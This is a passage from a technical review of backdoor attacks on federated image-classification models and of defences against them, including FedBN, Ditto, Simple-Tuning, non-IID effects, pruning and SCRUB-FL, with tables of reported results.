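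FedBN shares everything except the batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network. For each channel, such a layer computes

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Here $x$ is the incoming signal, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are its mean and standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a scale and a shift that the network learns. During training, the layer keeps running estimates of the mean and standard deviation for later use.

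Suppose a shared layer detects the trigger and produces a normalised signal of 5, and the next unit outputs zero for any negative input. With a scale of $\gamma = 1$ and a shift of $\beta = -1$, the malicious client's copy passes on a signal of 4. An honest client that has learned $\gamma = 0.1$ and the same $\beta$ gets −0.5, so the next unit outputs zero.

Qin and colleagues found that FedBN kept the success rates of all four attacks below 20% on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. This protection depends on clients learning different normalisation layers, and it disappeared in the ResNet-18 when the data were IID.

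Keeping only half of the layer private, the learned scale and shift, worked even better against the blended attack than FedBN did. When only the other half, the running estimates, was private, the attack success rate reached 90% on the ResNet-18. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from the learned values. Both variants had lower clean accuracy than FedBN on the ResNet-18.

### Ditto's tie to the global model

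Ditto gives every client a complete personal model, so it might seem to personalise more than FedRep does. But the client trains that model with a penalty for moving away from the global one:

$$\min_{\theta_i}\ \mathcal{L}_i(\theta_i) + \lambda\,\lVert \theta_i - \theta_g \rVert_2$$

$\theta_i$ are the weights of client $i$'s personal model, $\theta_g$ are the weights of the global model, and $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss on the client's own data. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the two models' weights closer together.

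The two-weight traffic-sign detector shows why this is a problem. The global model's trigger weight is $b = 10$, and clean signs give the personal model's $b$ no gradient. Only the penalty and weight decay act on it. If the penalty is $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(b-10)^2$, which is easier to work with, and the weight decay is 0.0005 as before, $b$ settles where the two pulls cancel:

$$\lambda\,(b - 10) + 0.0005\,b = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad b = \frac{10\,\lambda}{\lambda + 0.0005}$$

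With $\lambda = 0.1$, the personal model ends up with $b = 9.95$. Weakening the penalty tenfold, to $\lambda = 0.01$, still gives $b = 9.52$. The personal model therefore acquires the backdoor even if it started without one, because nothing in the client's data counteracts the penalty.

Qin and colleagues compared the same two values of $\lambda$ in real networks. The smaller value reduced the attack success rate only slightly and made training much slower. Fan and colleagues removed the penalty from Ditto and two similar methods, and attack success rates in the personal models fell from between 60% and 80% to about 10%. But without the penalty, a Ditto client trains alone and loses the benefit of joining the federation.

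### Simple-Tuning

FedRep has to be in place from the beginning of training. Qin and colleagues therefore designed Simple-Tuning, which gives a client a private head after ordinary federated training has ended:

1. The client downloads the finished global model.
2. It replaces the weights of the head with random numbers.
3. It freezes all the other layers.
4. It trains the new head on its own examples for 10 passes, at a learning rate of 0.005.

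They compared this with training the old head, without replacing it first. The table shows their results for CIFAR-10 models trained with plain averaging.

| Network | Trigger | Attack success before | Old head trained further | Simple-Tuning | Clean accuracy, before → after Simple-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Patch | 89.2% | 90.1% | 39.3% | 78.1% → 80.9% |
| ResNet-18 | Blended | 97.5% | 97.4% | 47.2% | 78.1% → 81.1% |
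| Small network | Patch | 76.5% | 71.0% | 6.4% | 74.4% → 76.0% |
| Small network | Blended | 76.7% | 77.1% | 13.8% | 74.5% → 76.1% |

Attack success rates after Simple-Tuning were within four points of these when the models came from Ditto instead.

Almost all of the benefit came from replacing the head. In the traffic-sign example, fine-tuning on clean signs doesn't change $b$, so it stays at 2 in the old head but near zero in a new one.

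If triggered images formed a completely separate cluster, a new head would assign them to a roughly arbitrary class, and about one in ten would land in the target class by chance. The small network came close to this rate. In the ResNet-18, 39% to 47% still landed in the target class, which suggests that its triggered images were partly mixed with that class, where a new head alone can't separate them.

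Across its eight tests, Simple-Tuning reduced the average attack success rate from 84% to 27% without changing the extractor. A new head worked less well in the central experiments by Min and colleagues, where it still left an average rate of 53% even though they also trained the rest of the network.

One possible reason is that half of the malicious client's images carried the trigger, although these images made up only 0.55% of the whole federation's data. With such a large share of triggered images, the client's local training may have produced separate features for them. Training on pooled data never concentrates the poisoned images in this way.

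A less encouraging possibility is that some clients' new heads could hardly predict the target class at all. If a client has no trucks in its data, its new head has no examples from which to learn to predict "truck". If "truck" is the target class, the attack then fails on that client, but the model would also misclassify a genuine photograph of a truck. The accuracy figures would not reveal this, because Qin and colleagues tested each personal model on data from the clients, which may lack the same classes. Reporting the attack success rate separately for clients that do have images of the target class would show how much this matters. It can't fully explain the protection from private heads, since FedRep also protected clients when they all had the same mix of classes.

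Ye and colleagues tested Simple-Tuning independently on handwritten digits. Their models came from FedPer, a close relative of FedRep in which clients train the extractor and the private head together. Simple-Tuning roughly halved the already low success rates of three ordinary attacks, from 14%, 22% and 37% to 5%, 11% and 18%. The clients' private heads had never trained on triggered images, so the improvement can't have come from forgetting the trigger. The heads may have become more specialised in each client's own classes.

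Simple-Tuning did little against an attack designed to get past private heads, lowering its success rate only from 94% to 89%. Plain fine-tuning for 20 steps left the rate at 95%. This kind of backdoor is in the extractor and works with heads that have never seen the trigger, so another clean head makes little difference.

### The dispute over whether personalisation protects

*Lurking in the shadows* (Lyu, Han and colleagues, 2024) argues that a client's model loses ordinary backdoors when the client personalises it with clean data. This contradicts the finding that 50 passes changed nothing. *DCInject* (Birhan, Wesego and colleagues, 2026) contradicts the claim that private layers give good protection. It found that under FedBN, even a simple patch backdoor worked 95% of the time on CIFAR-10 and at least 92% on three other image datasets.

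The table compares results on CIFAR-10, always with similarly uneven data. It leaves out the new attacks that three of the papers introduce.

| Study | Average malicious share of each round's clients | Plain fine-tuning | Ditto | FedBN | FedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | 1% | 77%, unchanged (blended trigger, small network) | 71% to 96% (patch and blended triggers, both networks) | Below 20% (ResNet-18) | Below 20% |
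| Lyu and colleagues | 10% | 44% to 64% | 54% to 72% | 44% to 62% | 11% to 74% |
| Fan and colleagues | 10% | Not reported for the global model | 69% to 79% | 28% to 59% | 13% to 28% |
| Birhan and colleagues | 10% | Not tested | Not tested | 95% | Not tested |

How often the attacker took part probably explains much of the disagreement about private layers. Qin and colleagues included one malicious client every tenth round, while the three later studies averaged one per round. In the toy model of accumulation and decay, the higher rate makes the accepted backdoor ten times as strong, and a stronger backdoor could get through layers that stop a weaker one.

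Two experiments that varied the number of attackers support this. When Fan and colleagues reduced the number of malicious clients from ten to one, both ordinary attacks they tried did poorly under FedBN and FedRep. When Ye and colleagues increased the number from two to five, the success rate of an attack that enlarges its updates rose from 37% to 57% on handwritten digits. They also found that FedBN gave negligible protection when two of the five clients in every round were malicious.

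The presence of attackers can't explain everything, though. Fan and colleagues and Birhan and colleagues used the same number of clients, share of attackers and type of network, yet ordinary backdoors succeeded much less often under FedBN in the 2025 study than in the 2026 one. The triggers and attack methods differed, and training lasted 1,000 rounds in one study and 400 in the other. The one attack that both tested under FedBN succeeded 82% of the time in 2025 and 92% in 2026, so the later set-up may have been somewhat easier to attack.

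Lyu and colleagues' results are also less favourable to personalisation than their summary suggests. After local fine-tuning, four of the five ordinary attacks still worked at least 78% of the time on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and at least 86% on a set of network-traffic records. Clients fine-tuned for five passes over the photographs but only one over the traffic records.

The main results don't include success rates from before personalisation, so they can't show how much of the backdoor any client removed. On pictures of clothing, one attack ended with a success rate of 10.6%, but the rate was 10.4% with no attack, so the model may never have learned that backdoor. The FedBN figures add little, because on CIFAR-10 most of them match the plain fine-tuning figures to the decimal place.

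Fan and colleagues provide better evidence of forgetting because they measured the same models before and after fine-tuning. They took models that clients had already personalised with FedBN and trained them on clean local data for up to 45 steps, or about three passes over the data. The success rate of one ordinary backdoor fell from 59% to 40% after 15 steps, 32% after 30 and 18% after 45, while clean accuracy rose by two points. So a client can sometimes weaken a backdoor considerably with its own data, without losing accuracy.

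Starting from a FedBN model probably helped fine-tuning succeed here. FedBN had already kept part of the backdoor from working, and a little more training may have been enough to break the rest. A weaker attacker can't be the reason, because the attacker was more active than in the experiment where 50 passes failed.

The learning rate may also matter. The clients of Lyu and colleagues trained at 0.1, ten times the rate that Qin and colleagues list for fine-tuning. Five passes over 500 images in batches of 64 take about 40 steps, so the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate is about 4. That product is 8 for the 50-pass test, which should therefore have done more if only the total amount of training mattered. If the higher rate did help, it was because the individual steps were larger, and super-fine-tuning also relies on large steps. This remains a guess, because nobody has yet varied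 the learning rate on one backdoored global model in this setting.

The type of backdoor can matter more than any of these choices. In the same experiments by Fan and colleagues, 45 steps of clean training lowered the new attack's success rate by only two points under FedBN, to 80%, and by one point under FedRep, to 97%. They attribute this to an overlap between the trigger and what the model learns from clean images of the target class, which means fine-tuning maintains the backdoor.

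Fine-tuning on clean data can suppress a backdoor even when its trigger overlaps with that data. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) describes a backdoor in a federated question-answering model that is triggered by meaning rather than by a rare word. A few steps of fine-tuning on clients' ordinary data gradually suppressed it, presumably because that data contains similar meanings without the false answer. The server was the malicious party, so the clients could hardly have relied on it to clean the model.

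### The global model keeps its backdoor

Cleaning a private copy leaves the global model unchanged. If training continues, the client's next download contains the backdoor again, and the client has to repeat the cleaning. This takes fairly little compute with Simple-Tuning, since only the last layer needs training.

Sending the cleaned weights back to the server would not help much. Suppose one of ten clients in a round reduces the toy detector's trigger weight from 10 to 0 and submits the change as its update. The other nine have no examples with stickers and leave the weight almost unchanged. After averaging, the global model's trigger weight is about 9, and the backdoor still works.

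FedRep leaves a similar problem in the shared extractor, which still detects the trigger. Honest clients are safer because their heads don't respond to it. A new client that trains a head on clean data should get much the same protection. A new client whose data include even a few triggered images with the false label might be less protected, because 15 steps of training on such images were enough to reactivate the backdoor.

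## How the spread of data across clients changes the task

Clients rarely hold the same kinds of data. These differences (non-IID data) affect how well a malicious client can implant a backdoor, whether the server notices the malicious updates, how well fine-tuning on clean client data removes the backdoor, and how accurate the model is afterwards. Some of these effects can help the defender while others hurt, but papers often combine them into one claim that non-IID data make a federation more or less vulnerable. Researchers have measured some of the effects much better than others.

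### Label skew, feature skew and size imbalance

Label skew means clients hold the classes in different proportions, so one client may have mostly cats and another mostly ships. *CrowdGuard (2022)* distinguishes mild cases, where every client has every class but in different numbers, from severe ones, where clients lack a class or have only one or two classes. Feature skew means the same class looks different from client to client, as in FEMNIST, where each client holds one person's handwriting. Size imbalance means some clients have far more examples than others, which gives them more weight in the average. Real federations probably have all three at once.

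Researchers usually create label skew artificially by drawing each client's class shares from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of shares that add up to one. A single number, $\alpha$, controls how even the shares are. For ten classes with shares $q_1$ to $q_{10}$,

$$(q_1,\dots,q_{10}) \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha,\dots,\alpha), \qquad \mathbb{E}[q_c] = 0.1, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(q_c) = \frac{0.09}{10\alpha + 1}$$

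Each class makes up a tenth of a client's data on average, whatever the value of $\alpha$, but when $\alpha$ is small, the shares in individual clients can differ greatly from that average. The table shows what a client with 500 CIFAR-10 images might hold.

| $\alpha$ | Images per class, largest class first | Average number of missing classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 330, 110, 40, 15, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5 |
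| 0.5 | 190, 115, 75, 48, 30, 20, 12, 7, 3, 0 | 1 |
| 1,000 | About 50 of each | 0 |

Some researchers instead divide each class among the clients, which also makes the clients differ in size. With 100 clients and $\alpha = 0.5$, a CIFAR-10 client would have 500 images on average, with a standard deviation of about 220. An experiment on label skew can therefore also test the effect of size imbalance.

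The labels "IID" and "non-IID" don't reliably show how skewed the data were. Obioma, Sun and Mustafa (2025), in *Defending the Edge*, label $\alpha = 1$ as IID, although with ten classes a client's most common class would make up 29% of its data on average and its least common 1%. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) calls the same value highly non-IID and uses an $\alpha$ of up to a million to approximate IID data.

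### How well the backdoor takes hold

The best-known study of this question is *Curse or Redemption?* (Zawad, Ali and colleagues, 2021). It controlled label skew by limiting each client to at most $c$ of the $C$ classes in the dataset, and defined a heterogeneity index:

$$HI = 1 - \frac{c-1}{C-1}$$

The index is 0 if clients can hold every class and 1 if each holds only one. On CIFAR-10, a limit of five classes per client gives 0.56. At each index value, Zawad and colleagues ran the attack ten times, giving the malicious clients a different mix of classes each time. As the data became more uneven, the median attack success rate fell, but the results varied more between runs. The researchers suggest that a client with few classes overfits to the features of those classes, which then outweigh the trigger.

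In the same paper, attackers who adapted to uneven data regained much of their lost success, which weakens this apparent advantage for defenders. The set-up was also extreme, since half of the clients in every round were malicious.

Later experiments haven't confirmed the fall in the median. Obioma and colleagues made a tenth of all clients malicious and started a *Neurotoxin* attack after 2,000 rounds of honest training on CIFAR-10. Without a defence, the attack success rate rose slightly with skew, from 90% at $\alpha = 0.7$ to 91% at 0.5 and 94% at 0.2. In *FedGraph (2026)*, which studies language models, backdoors under plain averaging had a mean success rate of 62% at $\alpha = 0.1$, and the rate was also high with IID data.

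The finding that results vary more between runs when client data is uneven is better supported. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks (2025)* found a standard deviation of 17 points in the attack success rate at $\alpha = 0.1$, compared with 3 to 8 points at 0.4 and above. These runs used a defence, so some of the variation may come from the defence working better in some runs than in others. Either way, a single run on very uneven data is weak evidence that an attack or a defence works.

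### Whether the server spots malicious updates

Zawad and colleagues also compared the last layer of each client's model with that of the previous global model. As skew increased, the honest clients' layers became less similar to the global one, and could be even less similar than the malicious clients' layers. A filter based on how unusual an update is can then accept malicious clients and reject honest ones.

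Three papers from 2026 report how often the second error happens. *FedGraph* compared IID data with a split at $\alpha = 0.1$. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) tested its own filter and seven other defences on four image datasets at $\alpha = 0.5$, with 4 malicious clients among 20. *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (Kim, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used CIFAR-100 at $\alpha = 0.1$, with the same numbers of clients. Its filter, SURA, pushes each client's model towards wrong answers on ten clean images and rejects clients whose loss rises unusually fast.

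| Filter | Tested by | $\alpha$ | Honest updates wrongly flagged | Malicious updates caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedGraph | *FedGraph* | IID | 3% | 92% |
| FedGraph | *FedGraph* | 0.1 | 5% | 85% |
| SURA | Kim and colleagues | 0.1 | 1.65% | 95% |
| FedSurrogate | Abacha and colleagues | 0.5 | 1% to 9% | 99% to 100% |
| AlignIns | Abacha and colleagues | 0.5 | 6% to 58% | 30% to 100% |
| FLAME | Abacha and colleagues | 0.5 | 31% to 32% | 100% |
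| Snowball | Abacha and colleagues | 0.5 | 88% | 100% |

Abacha and colleagues blame uneven data for the high rates in the lower rows. That may be only partly right, because FLAME and Snowball flagged almost exactly the same share of honest clients on every dataset and under every attack. Rejecting 5 of the 16 honest clients gives 31%, and rejecting 14 gives 88%, so these filters probably kept a roughly fixed number of clients regardless of the data. Without an IID run for comparison, we can't tell how much of the error came from uneven data. *FedGraph* made that comparison and reported an increase of only two points.

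Rejecting honest clients can lower a model's accuracy on clean data. Snowball's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 55%, compared with 90% for plain averaging. SURA avoided this loss, but its rejection threshold didn't transfer well. When Kim and colleagues used the same threshold on CIFAR-10 with a different network, the average attack success rate rose from 0.5% to 26%, even though the data were less skewed.

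An average error rate also doesn't show which clients are rejected. If a filter flags 2% of honest updates at random, no client loses much. But a hospital with unusual patients could be flagged in most rounds, and the global model would then learn little from it. Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, judge clients partly by their behaviour over many rounds, because uneven data can distort the statistics of a single round. This should help a client that looks odd once by chance, but a client whose data are always unusual may look suspicious in every round.

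The first error, letting malicious updates through, usually gets worse with skew too. When Obioma and colleagues lowered $\alpha$ from 0.7 to 0.2, the attack success rate rose from 9% to 15% under FLAME and from 7% to 10% under FLTrust, which compares updates with one that the server trains itself. *MARS (2025)* found a much larger effect with another attack. FLAME's overall defence score was 86% at $\alpha = 10$ but only around 30% on more skewed data. However, *MARS* also found that the filter FLDetector did worse on IID data. In the tests by Obioma and colleagues, FoolsGold, which penalises clients for sending similar updates, let fewer attacks succeed at 0.2 than at 0.7.

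FeRA, a filter developed by Obioma and colleagues, shrinks suspicious updates to a tenth of their size instead of discarding them. It held the attack success rate below 2% at $\alpha$ = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.2, the most uneven split, clean accuracy was 84%, compared with 88% without a defence. At 0.5 and 0.7 the gap was less than one percentage point. Obioma and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the difficulty of learning from uneven data. However, their undefended model was no less accurate at 0.2 than at 0.7, so the filter was more likely weakening useful updates from honest clients.

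### How well clean client data remove the backdoor

Differences between clients' data can help defend against backdoors. Qin and colleagues tested FedBN, in which clients keep their normalisation layers private, on CIFAR-10 split in two ways. They first divided the images unevenly among 100 clients, with $\alpha = 0.5$, and then gave every client a random sample with the same number of images from each class (IID). FedBN protected the ResNet-18 against the blended trigger only when the data were uneven. The attack was also more successful in the small network when the data were IID.

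Clients with similar data learn similar normalisation layers, and these layers no longer block the trigger's signal. FedRep's private heads don't depend on differences between clients, and they protected clients in both versions.

The FedBN result doesn't show that fine-tuning works better when clients differ. Clients used FedBN throughout training, so the spread of data could affect both what the shared layers learned from the attacker and how well the private layers suppressed it. The comparison also covered only two levels of skew, both on CIFAR-10.

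If the server has evenly mixed clean data, skew among the clients may matter much less for cleaning. Fenaux and colleagues found similar attack success rates after server fine-tuning whether data were spread evenly or unevenly across clients. Zawad and colleagues gave the server an IID dataset a tenth as large as the full one and trained every client's model on it before averaging. This reduced the attack success rate from 76% to 26% on CIFAR-10, from 96% to 21% on FEMNIST and from 100% to 36% on tweets. Few servers would have that much suitable data, and the method needs access to individual models, which secure aggregation prevents.

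Zawad and colleagues also made each client wait at least 20 rounds before taking part again, to give honest training more time to overwrite the backdoor. The attack success rate then stayed at or below 23% at every level of skew. But their CIFAR-10 federation had 200 clients and normally used 20 per round, so a 20-round wait would leave an average of ten available per round. The smaller rounds may have contributed to the result.

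### A client with no examples of the target class

Suppose that the target class is "truck" and a client has no trucks, as is typically the case for about half of all clients at $\alpha = 0.1$. Fine-tuning on the client's other images pushes the model away from answering "truck", but a short calculation shows that the push is weak.

The head adds a constant, called a bias, to each class's score. With the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, the gradient for the truck bias is $p - y$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of "truck" and $y$ is 1 for a truck and 0 for anything else. This client's images all have $y = 0$, so each step lowers the bias by the learning rate $\eta$ times the current probability. As the bias falls, the probability shrinks with it. If it starts at a small value $p$, it is roughly $p\,e^{-F}$ once the bias has fallen by $F$. After $k$ steps,

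$$\frac{dF}{dk} = \eta\,p\,e^{-F} \quad\Rightarrow\quad F = \ln(1 + \eta\,p\,k)$$

With a learning rate of 0.01, an initial probability of 0.001 and 10,000 steps, the fall is $\ln(1.1)$, or about 0.1. If the trigger initially puts "truck" 6 units ahead of the correct class, "truck" is still 5.9 units ahead afterward. A fall of 6 units would take about 40 million steps. If the learning rate and the initial probability were each ten times larger, the fall after 10,000 steps would still be only 2.4.

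This illustration assumes that only the bias moves and that every image starts with the same probability. Real fine-tuning also changes the weights used to compute the truck score, which could lower that score considerably faster.

Stronger tuning, however, would make the client's model stop recognizing genuine trucks before it removed the backdoor. The bias applies to every input, so lowering it also lowers the scores of genuine trucks. If a photograph's truck score led the next class by 4 units, the photograph would be misclassified once the bias had fallen by more than 4, but the trigger would keep working until the bias had fallen by 6.

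Research on deleting a client's ordinary data from a model shows that this kind of forgetting can happen. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization (2026)* reports that fine-tuning on the remaining clients' data was enough to make the model forget the deleted data when $\alpha$ was close to 0 and each client held a class that nobody else had. At $\alpha = 10$ the model did not forget, because the remaining clients held similar data. Forgetting was the goal in that work, but it would harm a client that wants the model to keep recognising a class such as trucks.

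### What averaging does to one-sided corrections

Federated fine-tuning prevents most of this damage because some clients have trucks in their data. Suppose eight of the ten clients in a round have none, and each lowers the truck bias by 0.02. The other two have trucks that now score slightly too low, so each raises the bias by 0.08. The changes add up to zero, so averaging them leaves the bias unchanged.

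This opposition would occur in nearly every round. Even at $\alpha = 0.1$, the chance that ten randomly chosen clients all lack trucks is about one in a thousand. If that happened, clients with trucks would raise the bias again in later rounds.

Averaging therefore protects the model's ability to recognise trucks, but it also cancels the one crude pressure the other clients put on the target class. The honest clients cannot replace it with anything more specific, because none of them has triggered images with correct labels. One-sided data could also distort other contributions, such as the clients' votes in Wu and colleagues' pruning method, since a client without trucks may see the neurons that recognise them as unused.

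### Clean accuracy after tuning

Whether fine-tuning appears to reduce accuracy depends on the test images. If a client has images from only five of the ten classes, its tuned model might get 95% of those images right and never predict the other five classes. Its accuracy would then be 95% on the client's own data but 47.5% on a test set with equal numbers of images from every class.

Qin and colleagues tested each model on images from the clients' own datasets. This is reasonable if a client will only ever see the classes it already has, but it makes little sense for a hospital that needs the shared model because it might see a disease missing from its own records. Also reporting accuracy on all classes would show how much of an apparent gain comes from narrowing the model to the client's own classes. The gap between the two figures should be larger at $\alpha = 0.1$, where a client lacks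 about five classes, than at 0.5, where it lacks about one.

### Which combinations researchers have tested

The first four rows of the table show attack success in the experiments by Qin and colleagues. The last row shows attack success in the experiments by Fenaux and colleagues with eight malicious clients. "Not tested" marks combinations that neither group tried.

| Cleaning method | IID data | Label skew | Feature skew |
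|---|---|---|---|
| Local fine-tuning, two or three passes | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Local fine-tuning, up to 50 passes | Not tested | No change | Not tested |
| Simple-Tuning | Not tested | 84% → 27% on average | Not tested |
| FedBN throughout training | No protection in ResNet-18 | Below 20% in ResNet-18 | Tested on FEMNIST at one level only |
| Screening, then server fine-tuning | 14% to 36% | 13% to 38% | Not tested |

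None of these studies varied size imbalance by itself. Qin and colleagues didn't try local fine-tuning at $\alpha = 0.1$, where missing classes should cause the most trouble. No comparison of federated fine-tuning after an attack changes only the spread of data. The backdoor in Dao and colleagues' benchmark lasted much longer on CIFAR-10 than on FEMNIST, but the two datasets differed in their images as well as in how they were divided among clients.

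*FedBAP* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) targets the backdoor more directly and has been tested more broadly. Clients estimate what the trigger looks like and train the model to ignore it. Attack success stayed low at all three levels of skew, while most of the other defences got worse as the data became more uneven. But the attack continued during this training, so the experiment measured resistance to new malicious updates as well as removal of old ones.

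To isolate the effect on cleaning, researchers would have to start every test from the same backdoored global model. They could give copies to clients that each hold 500 images, with $\alpha$ set to 0.1, 0.5 or 1,000, and fine-tune every copy for the same number of steps. If they changed $\alpha$ before the attack instead, each group of clients would have a different backdoor to remove.

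## Methods that aim at the backdoor itself

Honest clients have no triggered images with correct labels, so their data provide almost no training signal for removing the backdoor. Feature Shift Tuning and clipped super-fine-tuning therefore force the weights to change regardless of where the backdoor is. Other methods use extra information about the backdoor, such as which neurons it uses, what its trigger might look like or which client planted it. How well these methods work depends largely on who supplies that information.

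### Pruning the neurons that clean data leave quiet

Conventional backdoors often rely on neurons that ordinary images hardly activate. In their 2020 method, Wu and colleagues ask the clients to find these neurons, since the server lacks the data:

1. Each client runs its own images through the finished model and records the average activation of every neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. It ranks the neurons from quietest to most active and sends the server only the ranking. In a variant, each client votes to keep or remove each neuron.
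3. The server averages the rankings or votes and removes the quietest neurons first. It stops when accuracy on a small validation set drops by more than one point between checks.
4. The clients fine-tune the pruned model together, usually for about ten rounds.
5. The server sets extreme weights in the same layer to zero. It starts with those furthest from the layer's average and continues until accuracy begins to fall.

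Rankings limit what a malicious client can do. With ten clients and 50 neurons, a client that moves one neuron from least active to most active shifts that neuron's average position by only 4.9 places. If clients sent raw activations instead, a malicious client could report any number.

Wu, Yang and colleagues explain the last step in *Toward Cleansing Backdoored Neural Networks in Federated Learning*, a later version of the same work. After pruning, most of the remaining neurons support the correct label, so the few that serve the backdoor need unusually large weights to override them. In a network with only 8 and 16 neurons in its two convolutional layers, the last step worked without any pruning, reducing the average attack success rate from over 99% to 3.2%. In a network with 20 and 50 neurons, it had no effect by itself, perhaps because the backdoor could spread over many neurons with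 ordinary weights.

The table gives average results for the whole procedure, with and without the fine-tuning step. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits.

| Dataset | Attack success before | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning | Clean accuracy before | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.7% | 8.4% | 4.7% | 98.3% | 94.4% | 96.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.7% | 1.9% | 6.4% | 88.1% | 82.5% | 86.4% |
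| CIFAR-10 | 87.6% | 13.0% | 32.7% | 72.4% | 71.0% | 71.5% |

Malicious clients also take part in the fine-tuning. They made up four of the ten clients on CIFAR-10, compared with one of ten on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning more than doubled the attack success rate and raised accuracy by half a point.

Pruning alone either destroyed a backdoor or barely weakened it. Wu and colleagues tried 18 combinations of true digit and target digit on MNIST. The attack success rate fell below 10% in five of them with the ranking variant and in seven with the voting variant. In all the others it stayed above 97%. For one combination, both variants removed 38 of the 50 neurons from the same model, but the attack success rate was 99.9% after one and 0.3% after the other. Which neurons the server removed evidently mattered more than how many.

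Pruning fails when the backdoor uses a neuron that the model also needs for clean inputs. Suppose one neuron in the traffic-sign detector responds only to stickers, while another responds with a strength of 4 to speed-limit signs and to stop signs with stickers. On clean data that are half speed-limit signs and half stop signs, the first neuron averages 0 and the second averages 2, so the server prunes the first one earlier. If the backdoor uses the first neuron, the server removes it without reducing accuracy. If the backdoor uses the second, removing it would also stop the model from recognising real speed-limit signs. The server stops pruning when accuracy falls, which leaves the backdoor in place. On MNIST, when the target was the digit 0, the attack success rate likewise fell only after the test accuracy had dropped.

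A server that keeps pruning anyway can severely reduce the model's accuracy on clean data. Wehbi and colleagues applied fine-pruning, the centralised forerunner of this method, to a federated model for German traffic signs. The attack success rate fell to about 10%, but clean accuracy fell from 96% to 42%.

Federated pruning is now mainly of historical interest. Its tests used small networks and simple pixel triggers, and the results depended heavily on the trigger. With the same cut-off for extreme weights, the final attack success rate on MNIST was 0.4% for a one-pixel trigger, 35% for three pixels and 1.4% for five. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which result to expect.

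### Learning the trigger from suspicious images

SCRUB-FL collects evidence about the trigger during federated training and uses it to clean the model afterwards. Each round has three additional steps:

1. After its usual training, each client looks for odd images in every class. One detector finds the direction in which the features of a class vary most and flags images that lie unusually far along it. Another splits the features into two clusters and flags the smaller one.
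2. The client trains a small generator, a network that turns random numbers into images, to imitate the flagged images.
3. The client sends the generator's weights to the server together with its update, and the server averages the generators.

Once training has finished, the server produces 1,000 images with the averaged generator and fine-tunes the global model for ten passes on the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = 3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{preserve}}$$

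$\mathcal{L}_{\text{preserve}}$ is the ordinary loss on 500 clean images. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$ is lowest when the model gives every class the same probability on a generated image, so the server needs neither the target class nor the correct label.

Suppose the generator produces a stop sign with a sticker for the two-weight traffic-sign detector. The model classifies it as a speed-limit sign with 99.8% confidence, and the forgetting loss pulls that confidence towards 50%. The gradient for the trigger weight $b$ is therefore about 0.5 before the tripling, while on clean signs it is zero. The pull ends once the confidence reaches 50%, so a low attack success rate afterwards doesn't mean that the model classifies the sign as a stop sign.

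Wehbi and colleagues tested the method with 100 clients and uneven data ($\alpha = 0.5$). Between 20% and 40% of the clients were malicious, and each put patch triggers on 30% of its images. Some attacks used a single trigger, some used several with different target classes, and some worked only when several triggers appeared together. The table gives averages over all of these. Neural Cleanse is an older method that reconstructs the smallest trigger it can find for each class and then trains the model to ignore it.

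| Method | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, traffic signs | Clean accuracy, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.39% | 81.67% | 99.08% | 96.18% |
| Fine-pruning | 8.67% | 72.65% | 9.78% | 42.43% |
| Neural Cleanse | 12.70% | 66.98% | 8.62% | 37.26% |
| SCRUB-FL | 4.04% | 77.88% | 3.88% | 91.23% |

The paper's headline result, an attack success rate of 3.88% with over 91% accuracy, is the average for traffic signs. SCRUB-FL lowered accuracy by about four to five points on both datasets.

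Its lead over the two older methods may partly reflect how the experimenters ran them. Neural Cleanse lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by almost 15 points in this comparison, but by less than one point on average when Zhu and colleagues applied it to centrally trained models. It also removed less of the backdoor in Zhu and colleagues' test, leaving an average attack success rate of 28%.

It is also unclear how much the generated images contribute. The clustering detector flags the smaller cluster in every class, whether or not it contains poisoned images, so honest clients train their generators on ordinary images. Honest clients are the majority, so most of what the server averages has nothing to do with the trigger. Wehbi and colleagues tried removing each detector in turn, which should have made the generators worse, but the attack success rate stayed below 10% in every case. A stronger test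 would replace the generated images with unrelated photographs. If that also removed the backdoor, the server would not need the generators.

SCRUB-FL's weakest assumption is that malicious clients poison their data but otherwise follow the protocol, including the detection and generator steps. The paper argues that they would comply to avoid exclusion, and that the software flags images without letting the client see or influence the choice. But only malicious clients have triggered images, so everything the server learns about the trigger comes from the participants with the most reason to hide it. A client that controls its own device could submit an uninformative generator, and the server has no check for this. Experiments with attackers who depart from the protocol would show how much protection remains.

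The assumption is more realistic in Google's newer keyboard design, where malicious clients supply data but don't run the training. But there the training program could run the detectors directly on the uploaded examples and exclude any they flag, so the generators would be unnecessary.

### Searching the model for its own trigger

Honest clients can look for the trigger without the attacker's help, because the backdoored model itself contains information about it. Molina-Coronado (2024), in *Client-Side Patching against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, has each client search for a small change $\delta$ that makes the model assign images of class $s$ to class $t$. The search minimises

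$$\mathcal{L}(\delta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \omega\,\lVert \delta \rVert_1$$

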